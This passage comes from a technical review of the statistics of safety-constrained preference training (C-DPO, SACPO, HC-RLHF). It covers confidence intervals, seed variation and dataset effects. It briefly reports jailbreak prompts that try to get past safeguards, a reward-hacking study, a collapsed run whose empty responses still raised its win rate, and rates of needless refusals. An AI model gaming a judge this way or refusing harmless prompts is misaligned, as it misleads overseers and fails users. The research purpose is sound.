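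How far the average cost falls below the limit matters as much as the size of the test. Liu and colleagues also trained a model at λ = 1, which had an average cost of −9.47 with a standard deviation of 12.41. Even if all five responses to each prompt had the same cost, the interval for that model would run only from −10.01 to −8.93. The interval for the method would reach 0 only if the between-run standard deviation were at least about 4.8. One run at λ = 1 is therefore fairly good evidence that the method meets the limit there, though the reward is lower, at 2.90 instead of 4.26. The ideal solution to the constrained problem normally lies exactly on the limit, so a method that tunes λ well will tend to produce the results that are hardest to confirm with one run.

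### Why statistics cannot replace a second run

Statistical corrections for clustering need several clusters to work. Qiu (2026) tested this on real language model results in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. One experiment used mathematics problems generated from templates, which are questions whose names and numbers can be changed. The standard deviation of the score over repeated draws was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still below the intended 95%.

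Qiu's second experiment used programming tasks from public code repositories. With 40 tasks from two repositories, resampling whole repositories produced 95% intervals that contained the true score 53% of the time. With all 40 tasks from one repository, the intervals never contained the true score, because there was only one repository to resample. Similarly, an analyst with a single training run has only one run to resample, so resampling cannot show how much results vary between runs.

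Qiu estimated the variation between sources from data outside the test, either other questions or earlier systems' results, and used it to widen the ordinary intervals. On the concentrated tests in both experiments, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. By analogy, a team that can do only one run could estimate the between-run standard deviation from repeated runs of a similar method. How well this would work for constrained alignment is unknown and would depend on how similar the two methods are.

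### SACPO's win rate on 83 prompts

A small test can leave large uncertainty even about a single model. One SACPO model, trained for helpfulness and then for harmlessness, has a reported harmlessness win rate of 0.805 ± 0.001, where the ± comes from repeated GPT-4 gradings. Wachi and colleagues measured it on 83 prompts. For a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts, the standard error from the choice of prompts is

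$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.805 \times 0.195}{83}} \approx 0.043$$

This is more than 40 times the printed figure and gives an interval from about 0.72 to 0.89. The calculation treats every comparison as a win or a loss, but ties seem to count as half a win, since the starting model scores exactly 0.500 against itself. Frequent ties would make the true error somewhat smaller.

The interval also relies on the normal approximation, which assumes that averages from repeated tests would follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked this assumption on simulated tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Bootstrap intervals had the same problem, and clustered standard errors were also unreliable with little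 data. For simple proportions, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that works better in small samples. SACPO's Wilson interval runs from 0.71 to 0.88, so the correction is minor here.

It matters much more near 0% or 100%, where safety results often lie. If a model gave no harmful answers to 83 prompts, the normal approximation would put the harmful share at 0% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval extends to 4.4%. This problem is much smaller for C-DPO's average over 2,000 prompts. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands of items.

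### What a paired comparison changes

Wachi and colleagues report a harmlessness win rate of 0.692 for the released Safe RLHF model on the same 83 prompts, which is 0.113 below the SACPO model's. If the two results came from separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 0.067 and the 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.24. In that case, the choice of prompts could explain the SACPO model's lead.

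The two models answered the same prompts, though, so an analyst can subtract one model's result from the other's on each prompt and compute the standard error of the differences. Prompts that are easy or hard for both models then largely cancel out. In terms of the two separate standard errors, the result is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A, s_B)}$$

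With a correlation of 0.5, which Miller uses as an illustration, the standard error would fall to 0.047 and the interval would run from 0.02 to 0.21. The interval would exclude zero for any correlation above about 0.26. The actual correlation can't be calculated from the published averages, because it requires the prompt-by-prompt results.

Pairing makes a comparison of two finished models more precise, but it does not remove the difference between their training runs, $u_A - u_B$. It also does not help show whether a model meets a cost limit, because the limit is a fixed number and there is no second set of scores to subtract. A win rate can't show this either, because a model can be safer than its starting point and still exceed the limit.

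### A safety test on held-out data

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build the uncertainty of the test into the decision to release a model. Their method, HC-RLHF, uses reinforcement learning, but the test at the end would work equally well after DPO. It first splits the prompts into a training set and a safety set. It then trains a model under a stricter constraint than the real one, to improve the chance of passing later. Finally, it scores the model's responses to the $m$ prompts in the safety set and calculates an upper bound on the expected cost:

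$$U = \bar{c} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average measured cost, $s$ is the standard deviation of the costs, and $t$ is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution that grows as the permitted failure probability δ shrinks. If $U$ is at or below the limit, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the user might keep the starting model.

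C-DPO's result shows that the choice of δ can change the decision. If we cautiously assume that the 2,000 prompts gave only 2,000 independent results, the model would pass at δ = 0.1, the value in the HC-RLHF experiments, where the upper bound is −0.10, but fail at δ = 0.05, where the bound is 0.03.

The safety set must not be used to produce or choose the model, because selection can bias the result. C-DPO, for example, kept the highest-reward model whose estimated cost met the limit. Models with high rewards tend to have costs near the limit, so a chance underestimate could lead to choosing a model that slightly exceeds it. Liu and colleagues avoided that bias by running the final test on different prompts, but they compared only the average cost with the limit and made no allowance for error.

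Retraining with new seeds until a model passes would weaken the guarantee in a similar way. Suppose every model slightly exceeds the limit and has a 10% chance of passing. In ten attempts, each with a fresh safety set, the chance that at least one model passes is 65%. If every attempt used the same safety set, the chance would probably be lower, but still above 10%.

### What the guarantee covers

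Chittepu and colleagues prove that the procedure returns a model over the limit with probability at most δ, where the probability is over the random draw of the data. If someone repeated the whole procedure many times with new prompts and δ = 0.1, at most 10% of the repetitions would return a model over the limit. The proof doesn't require training to succeed or to give similar models each time, because the test applies to the finished model regardless of how it was produced. Large variation between runs therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee, but the procedure would return no model more often.

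The theorem counts a run as safe when the test returns no model, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that in 100 repetitions, 95 models slightly exceed the limit and five meet it comfortably. The test might wrongly pass nine or ten of the 95, along with all five that meet the limit. This would satisfy the guarantee, yet about two thirds of the returned models would exceed the limit. To judge the training method, a reader also needs to know how often the test returned no model.

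In the main check of the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, each on a resampled training set of 1,000 items. Every model passed, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. This is far more repetition than the C-DPO, SACPO or MoCAN papers describe, although 30 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0 for the failure rate, an example of the collapse that Bowyer and colleagues describe, and doesn't give the spread of cost across the 30 models. A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five cost limits, with only one trial at each limit. HC-RLHF met all five, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

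The proof also assumes that average costs follow a bell curve, which is reasonable for the 4,000 safety prompts in the experiments. Hoeffding's inequality, the paper's alternative, needs only a known range of possible costs, but its margin is wider. If costs could range from −50 to 50 with a standard deviation of 16.70, a model tested on 4,000 prompts would need an average cost of −1.70 or lower to pass at δ = 0.1 with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with −0.34 for the t-test. Neither version covers prompts that change after release, for example when users find new ways to phrase harmful requests.

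Most seriously, the guarantee depends on the learned cost model. The theorem defines a violation by that model's scores, so a response wrongly rated as harmless counts as harmless in the guarantee. In HC-RLHF, the zero point of those scores is also uncertain, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons between responses and left out the safety marks that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. A model can therefore pass the test at a limit of 0 with high confidence even though it is unclear how safe its responses are.

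## How much does DPO vary from one seed to another?

Nobody appears to have published a between-run standard deviation for the expected cost of a model trained with constrained DPO. The closest evidence comes from ordinary DPO, mostly on tasks unrelated to safety. Some of these experiments show a spread of less than one percentage point between seeds, others show several points, and occasionally a run fails outright.

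### Twenty variants of DPO with five seeds each

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model 100 times, using 20 variants of the DPO loss with five seeds each. The training pairs came from the model's own answers to school mathematics problems. Li tested the trained models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 word problems in which an answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly. Li used greedy decoding and no judge, which removes two of the usual sources of evaluation noise.

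Ordinary DPO solved 49.76% of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of 2.27 percentage points over the five runs. With that spread, two DPO runs would differ by about 2.6 points on average. Across the 20 variants, the standard deviations ranged from 0.60 to 5.13 points, with a median of 2.2.

Li reran DPO with three seeds after discovering that the seed had no effect in many of the earlier runs. The rerun averaged 49.08%, with a reported standard deviation of 0.61. The average was nearly the same as before, but the standard deviation fell by almost three quarters.

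### A seed that had no effect

The fault was in the code that orders the training data. PyTorch, the software library Li used, shuffles the examples with a component called DistributedSampler, which has its own seed, 0 by default. Li's code did not pass each run's seed to the sampler, so every run used the examples in the same order.

Nothing else in those runs depended on the seed. At 1.5B parameters, Li trained all the model's weights from the same checkpoint, so there was no adapter to initialize randomly. The GPU arithmetic also happened to be repeatable. Seeds 42, 123 and 456 therefore produced identical models, and DPO scored exactly 51.18% with each.

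An unsuspecting reader would take a standard deviation of 0.0 to mean that the results are very stable. Comparing the losses or final weights of two runs quickly catches the mistake. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* had a milder version of the same fault.

Li corrected the code and retrained five methods at 1.5B parameters. SFT in the table is supervised fine-tuning, which trains on correct answers without pairs. IPO and SimPO are two of the 20 variants. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and SimPO drops the reference model and adjusts for response length. The last column uses the usual formula for the standard deviation.

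| Method | Before the fix | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90 | 55.19 | 53.98 | 54.36 | 0.72 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54 | 52.16 | 52.01 | 52.24 | 0.27 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 | 51.15 | 2.17 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 | 49.08 | 0.75 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85 | 38.06 | 41.09 | 38.67 | 2.18 |

The single data order in the original runs happened to favor DPO and SimPO. DPO scored 2.1 points above its new average and SimPO 4.8 points above, and each original score was higher than all three new ones for that method. A paper with one run per method would have reported these scores with no indication that they were high by luck.

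Li reports a standard deviation of 0.61 for DPO instead of 0.75 because Li divides by the number of runs, while the usual formula divides by one less. The difference is larger with fewer runs. Two DPO runs with a 3B model scored 16.45% and 12.43%, and Li reports a standard deviation of 2.01. The usual formula gives 2.84. The ± value for one reinforcement-learning method in the same results matches the usual formula, so the reported standard deviations are not all comparable.

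Li suggests that DPO may be less stable at 3B than at 1.5B, but two runs at 3B and three at 1.5B are too few to tell. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation at 1.5B is 0.4 to 4.7 points, which includes the 2.84 observed at 3B. If the true standard deviations were equal, the observed ratio between them would be at least this large about 6% of the time.

The seed-42 results at 3B may come from runs made before the fix. DPO's score of 16.45% and SimPO's only score, 6.90%, are both unchanged from before the fix, although at 1.5B the fix changed every method's seed-42 result. Even if these are the old runs, the two DPO scores at 3B would still come from different data orders, so the gap between them would be a real difference between runs.

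The fix did not extend to the 7B models. Li trained these with LoRA adapters, whose starting values are normally random, yet reports a deviation of 0.0 over two seeds for each of SFT, DPO and SimPO. Presumably the seed did not affect the adapters either. If so, the 7B results, including the finding that the ranking of methods changes with model size, come from one distinct run per method.

### Identical losses and different scores

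The bug does not explain one result of the 100-run experiment. According to Li, 12 of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same training loss in all five runs because they shared the faulty sampler. If those runs also produced the same weights, they should have had the same test scores. But the standard deviation of the test scores is at least 0.60 for all 20 variants.

Evaluation noise could account for some of this. Yuan and colleagues showed in hardware experiments that greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that when models answered the same harmful requests again under greedy decoding, their responses switched between refusal and compliance on 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model. Some of those switches were errors by the judge.

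Such switches would have to be implausibly common to explain Li's figures, though. If each problem's result varies independently between evaluations, the standard deviation of the overall score can be no larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1319}} \approx 1.4 \text{ percentage points,}$$

and it reaches that only if every answer is a coin toss. With 12% of the answers tossed at random, it would be about 0.5 points. Eighteen of the 20 variants have a larger spread than 1.4. Many answers would have to change in the same direction at once, as they might if the evaluations ran on different hardware or with different software settings. That did not happen in the main comparison, where three identical DPO models got identical scores.

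Other explanations are possible. Two different models can end with the same loss if the loss has reached zero at the computer's numerical precision, or the table of scores may mix runs from before and after the fix. Li released the raw evaluation outputs, so someone could check. Until then, the 2.27 for DPO is a poor estimate of variation between training seeds. The 0.75 from the corrected rerun is a better one, though it comes from only three runs.

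### What five runs can detect

Li found that none of the variants significantly outperformed ordinary DPO. How informative this is depends on the experiment's power, the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of one percentage point, or 0.8 standard deviations.

That claim is wrong by a wide margin. A t-test comparing two methods with $n$ runs each depends on

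$$\delta = d\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sigma_{\text{run}}}$$

where $d$ is the real difference in units of the between-run standard deviation. With five runs each and the usual 5% threshold, the measured difference has to exceed 2.31 estimated standard errors to count as significant. To pass that bar 80% of the time, δ must be about 3.2, so $d$ must be about 2.0. At $d = 0.8$ the power is only about 20%, and raising it to 80% would take 26 runs of each method.

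Li also made 19 comparisons with DPO and used the Bonferroni correction to lower the significance threshold for each from 5% to 0.26% (5% divided by 19). This is good practice, because 19 tests at the 5% level would often produce a false winner. But the lower threshold raises the difference needed for 80% power to about 3.4 standard deviations and cuts the power at $d = 0.8$ to around 2%.

With the standard deviation of 2.27 from the 100-run experiment, the difference needed is about 4.6 points before the correction and 7.7 after it. Even with the rerun's smaller standard deviation of 0.75, it is 1.5 points before and 2.6 after, so a one-point improvement would usually have gone undetected.

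ORPO, a variant that adds a supervised term to the preference loss, scored 4.12 points higher than DPO. The ordinary 95% interval for its lead runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points, but the interval that matches the corrected threshold runs from roughly −2 to 10, so the experiment doesn't settle whether ORPO is better. It may well be several points better on this task, which would make sense given that plain SFT also beat DPO.

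The corrected rerun is also evidence against the headline claim. All three IPO runs scored higher than all three DPO runs, by 3.2 points on average, and a t-test on those six scores gives a p-value of about 0.01. The result that does hold up is that SimPO does worse than DPO at this size. The gap is 11.5 points, which is far too large for seed variation to explain.

Smaller experiments are even less conclusive. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) includes a DPO pilot with three pairs of runs, in which the differences were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. All three are positive, but the 95% interval for the average runs from −0.023 to 0.069. With only three pairs, an exact test over all sign flips cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.25, whatever the results. The paper sensibly treats the pilot as inconclusive and warns that failing to find a benefit does not show that there is none.

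### Experiments where the seed mattered little

Seed variation looks much less troublesome in some other DPO experiments. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on answers to opinion surveys. They varied the share of answers from each of two groups, such as supporters of two political parties. They then calculated an agreement score from 0 to 1 based on how often the model gave each group's majority answer. A score of 0.5 means no preference for either group.

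Over three seeds, the typical standard deviation of this score was between 0.012 and 0.076. DPO had the lowest standard deviation on all three models. By comparison, changing the mix of opinions in supervised fine-tuning moved one model's score from 0.00 to 0.99, an effect too large for any plausible seed variation to hide.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, used DPO for a different task, training a model to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activations. Across five seeds, DPO improved two scores for recovered information by an average of 0.089 and 0.070, with standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.009. The larger gain is about 20 times its standard error, and even one run would probably have led to the right conclusion.

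In a third example, *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) trained models to choose between strategies for solving mathematics problems. They describe their main results as means and standard deviations over three seeds, but their main tables contain only the means, so this example is harder to judge than the first two. On the three tests closest to the training data, the average gain over the untrained model was between 5.8 and 6.3 points for all seven base models. Such similar gains suggest little variation between runs. But each test had only 150 problems, so one problem is worth two thirds of a point, and without the standard deviations it is hard to say why the gains are so similar.

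### A 35B model where the seed outweighed the interventions

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, had the opposite experience. They taught several models to reason in Greek, using supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, not DPO. For weeks they compared training datasets and recipes using one run of each, and explained the differences. Then they retrained one configuration of a 35B Qwen model with three seeds, varying the adapter's starting values and the data order.

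The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This range of 7.7 points was larger than every measured effect of data or recipe, and the check overturned five conclusions that had already been written down. A difference of 6.9 points between two kinds of recipe held up because it had been estimated from 15 separately trained models.

The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but with three runs its 95% interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7. Nearly all of the spread comes from the one bad run. With only seeds 42 and 44, the gap would have been 0.2 points, and the seed would have seemed hardly to matter. If one run in three goes wrong in this way, which is a guess based on a single failure, three runs would all look fine about 30% of the time. The other three-seed experiments, which showed little spread, could therefore have missed a similar failure.

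### Refusal and harmlessness after DPO

The best evidence on safety comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started from 75 base models with 1 billion parameters, covering 25 pretraining datasets with three seeds per dataset. From each base model they trained two safety-tuned models, 150 in all, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The training was the same for both except for the order of examples. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in a trick meant to get past safeguards, 20 times each. A judge model marked which responses were refusals.

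Two models that shared a base model and differed only in the seed of the safety training failed on nearly the same prompts. The correlation between their per-prompt failure rates was 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. With a different pretraining seed, the correlation fell to 0.811.

This correlation is only partly reassuring for constrained alignment experiments, which also train from a shared checkpoint. A cost limit applies to the average, and a correlation doesn't show whether two models have the same average. If one model complied five points more often than the other on every prompt, the correlation would still be perfect.

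The level did vary. Chang and colleagues divided the variance in the models' average failure rates into three parts. The pretraining data accounted for 49%, the base model within each dataset for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%, with an interval from 11% to 37%. They also report that a single model's failure rate typically lies 3.44 percentage points from the average for its pretraining data. Combining these figures gives a rough between-run standard deviation for safety training of

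$$3.44 \times \sqrt{\frac{19}{19+32}} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points.}$$

This estimate covers the supervised stage and DPO together. It also relies on labels from a judge that misses many refusals. Those labels gave an average failure rate of 53%, which an audit lowered to 28%. The true spread may therefore be smaller.

A shift of two percentage points in the refusal rate could still matter for a constraint. If complying with a harmful request instead of refusing it raised a response's cost by 20 on average, the shift would change the average cost by 0.4 on a test made up of such requests. The C-DPO model at λ = 0.4 was only 0.58 below its limit. The figure of 20 is invented, but it is not far from the standard deviation of 16.70 among individual costs in the C-DPO experiment.

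In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found much larger variation between seeds with online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new responses during training and learns from fresh labels on them. They trained LoRA adapters on three small models with three seeds each and measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's on harmlessness data. With GPT-5-mini or a strong reward model as the judge, the standard deviation of this win rate was between 0.010 and 0.052. With weaker judges, it was as high as 0.387.

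That extreme case was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an average win rate of 0.737. Two runs near 0.96 and one near 0.29 would produce these figures. Its accuracy on general tests fell by 11.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 16.0, which fits two runs that lost about two points and one that lost about 30. Oh and colleagues attribute the large deviations in their experiments to individual seeds that collapsed.

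In one closely tracked collapse, the model's responses shrank from an average of 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty. The win rate had still risen above 0.70. The paper lists the judge in that run as a safety model but gives the name of Safe RLHF's reward model, which rates helpfulness. A model that always returns an empty response would presumably meet any reasonable cost limit, so a satisfaction rate means little unless the reward is reported with it.

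Safety scores also vary by seed after other kinds of training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured how harmful models became after ordinary fine-tuning, with five seeds per setting. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. Part of that gap came from sampling the responses.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for three ways of training an 8B Qwen model on its own outputs. At matching points in training, the rate of unsafe responses to harmful prompts differed by at most 0.023 between seeds. The rate of needless refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, differed by up to 0.080. These are the largest gaps in 35 comparisons for each score, so typical gaps were smaller. If constrained DPO behaves the same way, its rate of needless refusals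 may vary more between seeds than its rate of unsafe responses.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement is about the size of the effects rather than the size of the noise. The table puts the results on a common scale by multiplying scores from 0 to 1 by 100.

| Experiment | Training | Seeds | Between-run standard deviation, in points | Effect under study, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
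| Li, 1.5B, corrected rerun | DPO, all weights | 3 | 0.75 | 3.2 (IPO over DPO) |
| Li, 3B | DPO, all weights | 2 | 2.84 | 3.8 (DPO over the starting model) |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues | Supervised, DPO and reinforcement learning | 3 | 1.2 to 7.6 | Up to 99 (mix of opinions) |
| Zhao and colleagues | DPO with LoRA | 5 | 1.0 and 0.9 (of the gain) | 8.9 and 7.0 (gain from DPO) |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised, with LoRA | 3 | 4.4 | Up to 6.9 (data and recipes) |
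| Chang and colleagues | Supervised, then DPO | 2 per base model | About 2 (estimated) | 3.5 (spread between pretraining datasets) |
| Oh and colleagues, harmlessness | Online DPO with LoRA | 3 | 0.3 to 38.7 | 5 to 48 (lead over the starting model) |

The "small" variation in value preferences is no smaller than Li's corrected figure for DPO. It seems small because the opinions in the training data changed the score so much. In constrained alignment papers, the difference between a model trained with a cost limit and one trained without it can also be large, but the distance between a tuned model and its limit, or between two competing methods, is often small.

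The variation between seeds also depends on what is measured, even in the same models. In the 35B experiment, accuracy fell by more than seven points in the bad run, while the typical length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words in all three runs. The share of answers that lacked the requested final line varied much more, at 10%, 41% and 3%. The scoring program looks for that line first, so a small change in how the model ends its answers can make a large difference to the score. Li's 3B result probably has a similar weakness. Before training, that model had 63% of its answers right under lenient scoring but only 11% under strict scoring, so its score depended heavily on formatting.

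Refusal is a similar switch. If a model is close to the border between answering and refusing, a slight change in its weights can flip its behaviour on many prompts, and the cost of each of those responses may jump. Average cost might therefore vary more across seeds than a smoother quantity such as response length. Nobody has tested this on constrained models.

Some scores vary little because they are already near their maximum. All three 35B models, for example, reasoned in Greek almost all the time. A very safe model may look stable across seeds for the same reason, and its stability would be little evidence of how much models trained to stay close to a cost limit vary.

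Model size is a less convincing explanation. The standard deviation rises from 0.75 points at 1.5B to 2.84 at 3B and 4.4 at 35B, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily, and the 35B figure comes from supervised training on another task. Oh and colleagues saw the reverse in one part of their work. Their 7B model had standard deviations of only 0.1 to 2.7 points, smaller than many of those for their 2B and 3B models. Size may not be the reason, because the 7B model also had a lower learning rate and better judges.

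How the training data are produced probably matters more. Every run of ordinary DPO learns from the same fixed pairs, but in online DPO the model generates its own training data. A small early difference between runs therefore changes what the model learns from next, and can grow. This could help explain why the worst collapses in the table come from online training. C-DPO falls in between, because it keeps the responses fixed but relabels them in each round.

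LoRA alone cannot explain why some experiments vary so much between seeds. It adds a source of randomness that training all the weights does not have, and both the 35B experiment and the collapsing online runs used it. But Zhao and colleagues also used LoRA, and their results hardly varied. None of these experiments measures the spread between runs with and without LoRA while keeping everything else the same. For a 7B model trained with constrained DPO and LoRA, the existing figures are compatible with a standard deviation of one point or of five.

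## How much do results depend on the dataset and the hyperparameters?

Changing the training data or one hyperparameter can move a DPO result by ten points or more, which is more than most of the seed variation researchers have measured for DPO at fixed settings. The direction of the change is often hard to predict. Published sweeps also tend to try many settings once each, so a good result may come partly from the setting and partly from luck.

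### Why a small β magnifies differences in the data

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the model that would minimise the DPO loss exactly. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the share of preferred responses to prompt $x$ that are response $y$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ the same share among the rejected responses. If the dataset pairs the two kinds independently, the best model is

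$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The sensitivity comes from the exponent, 1/β. If a response is 10% more common among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones, its weight grows by a factor of $1.1^{10}$, or 2.6, at β = 0.1 and by a factor of about 14,000 at β = 0.01. If a second sample of pairs puts the difference at 5%, the factors become 1.6 and 130. Switching samples therefore changes the weight by a factor of 1.6 at the larger β and by more than 100 at the smaller one.

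The SACPO theory is consistent with this. Wachi and colleagues bound how far their model can exceed the limit, and the bound grows exponentially with the ratio of the error in the estimated scores to β. The actual excess may be smaller than the bound, but a weak penalty (a small β) leaves more room for errors in the data to affect the result.

Actual training does not reach the minimum in the formula. Almost every response in a real dataset appears only once, as either preferred or rejected, so the ratio is infinite or zero. A flexible enough model can always lower the loss a little more by widening the gap between the two responses in each pair, and in practice it stops moving because training ends. The learning rate (the size of each update) and the number of epochs (complete passes through the data) therefore affect how far it moves from the reference model, although in theory only β and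 the data should.

### How preferred responses can become less likely

The DPO loss depends on the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected response, measured relative to the reference model, and this gap can widen while both responses become less likely. Suppose training starts from the reference model, halves the probability of the preferred response and cuts that of the rejected one to a hundredth of its starting value. At β = 0.1, the loss for that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.52. The probability lost by both responses has to go to other responses.

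Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, trace the problem to the gradient, the slope that determines each update. If $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the current probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} / \partial \pi^-}{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} / \partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

Once the preferred response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the DPO loss is 100 times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected response's probability as to an equal change in the preferred response's. Yan and colleagues argue that DPO then mostly makes rejected responses less likely, and that preferred responses become less likely too because the two share many words and patterns.

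The first half of this argument depends on the choice of units. The two slopes are equal and opposite when measured against log probabilities, and both shrink as the gap widens. The shared wording is the more convincing part of the explanation.

Yan and colleagues showed the whole sequence in a toy experiment, training a tiny network to choose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four responses could be preferred, four served as rejected ones, and two never appeared in the training pairs. The preferred responses became more likely at first, but later in the 2,000 epochs their probability fell and that of the two unseen responses rose. The effect was mildest when the network initially gave both preferred and rejected responses a fairly high probability, as happens when the pairs come from the model's own output. Language models usually train for only a few epochs, so the experiment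 is weak evidence of how large the effect is in practice, but it shows that the phase a model ends in can depend on the epoch at which training stops.

Pan and colleagues prove a seemingly opposite result, that a training step leaves the probability of a response unchanged if the response is missing from the data. This cannot be literally true of a language model, which uses the same weights for every response. But they are right on the narrower point that DPO has no direct signal to make a good response more likely if no training pair contains anything like it.

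Whether a model meets a cost limit depends heavily on where the lost probability goes. The average cost falls if it goes to refusals and rises if it goes to new ways of complying with harmful requests. The loss has no term that favours either outcome for responses outside the data. Neither paper measured cost, so how often this affects a constrained model is unknown.

### Which pairs the data contain

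Pan and colleagues also tested how much the quality of the pairs matters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs built from five responses per prompt, which a reward model had ranked from best to worst. On prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, they first kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied the preferred one from low-ranked to best. The score on AlpacaEval 2, a length-corrected test of conversational answers, rose from 25.8 to 36.5. When they instead kept the best response as the preferred one and varied the rejected one, the score ranged only from 33.6 to 36.5.

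The choice of dataset made an even larger difference. The same best-against-worst recipe scored 20.9 with prompts from Open Assistant 2, another public dataset. Open Assistant 2 supplied 4,603 prompts and UltraFeedback 41,633, so the 15.6-point gap between them combines the effects of prompt quantity and content.

Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback models scored 79.3, 78.6, 79.5 and 80.4 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K as the preferred responses improved. The second score is 0.7 points lower than the first, although Pan and colleagues write that better preferred responses raised the scores on every test. The scores are averages over three seeds, but the paper reports no spread, so a reader cannot tell whether the dip is due to chance. The ten-point rise on AlpacaEval 2 is much harder to attribute to chance.

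In constrained DPO, changing λ also changes which responses the model is trained to prefer. But if both responses in a pair are harmful, the preferred one is harmful at any λ.

Much of the training effect may come from a small share of the prompts. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sample pairs of responses to a prompt, compute the probability that people would prefer the first response in each pair, and take the variance of these probabilities. They prove that the gradient from a prompt cannot exceed a constant times the cube root of this preference variance. A question such as whether the assistant is an AI gets nearly the same answer every time, so its variance is low and training on it changes the model little. The variance can be higher for a question about how to hack a computer, because the responses can range from instructions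 to a refusal.

On UltraFeedback with its original annotations, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on all of them. If a similar share applied to the 15,000 pairs used for C-DPO, the dataset's effective size would be closer to 1,500, and random error from the choice of pairs would be about three times as large as expected from 15,000 pairs. Nobody has checked this for safety data.

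*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five widely used DPO datasets on two base models and notes that earlier work lacked a comprehensive side-by-side evaluation. Two are general collections, two concern helpfulness and one concerns code, so none is specifically about safety.

### Learning rates and epochs

The largest hyperparameter sweep is in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, by Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google (2025). They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model more than 3,500 times, using 17 algorithms. For each algorithm, they tried all 27 combinations of three learning rates, three weights for the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, and three values of one other setting. They repeated this on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts with a reward model as the scorer, the same task with a rule-based scorer, and answering prompts from a helpfulness and harmlessness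 dataset. Their version of DPO is online, so the results may not carry over to DPO on fixed pairs.

Low learning rates usually worked best. In the published list of best settings, 33 of 48 entries use $10^{-7}$, the lowest rate in the paper's reported search range, and DPO's best rate was $10^{-7}$ on all three tasks. Because this rate is at the edge of the range, a lower one might do better still. IPO, the variant with a squared loss, had a different best rate on each task, and the highest was ten times the lowest. Spangher and colleagues suggest that a low learning rate and a strong penalty are partly interchangeable, and that using both may constrain the model too much.

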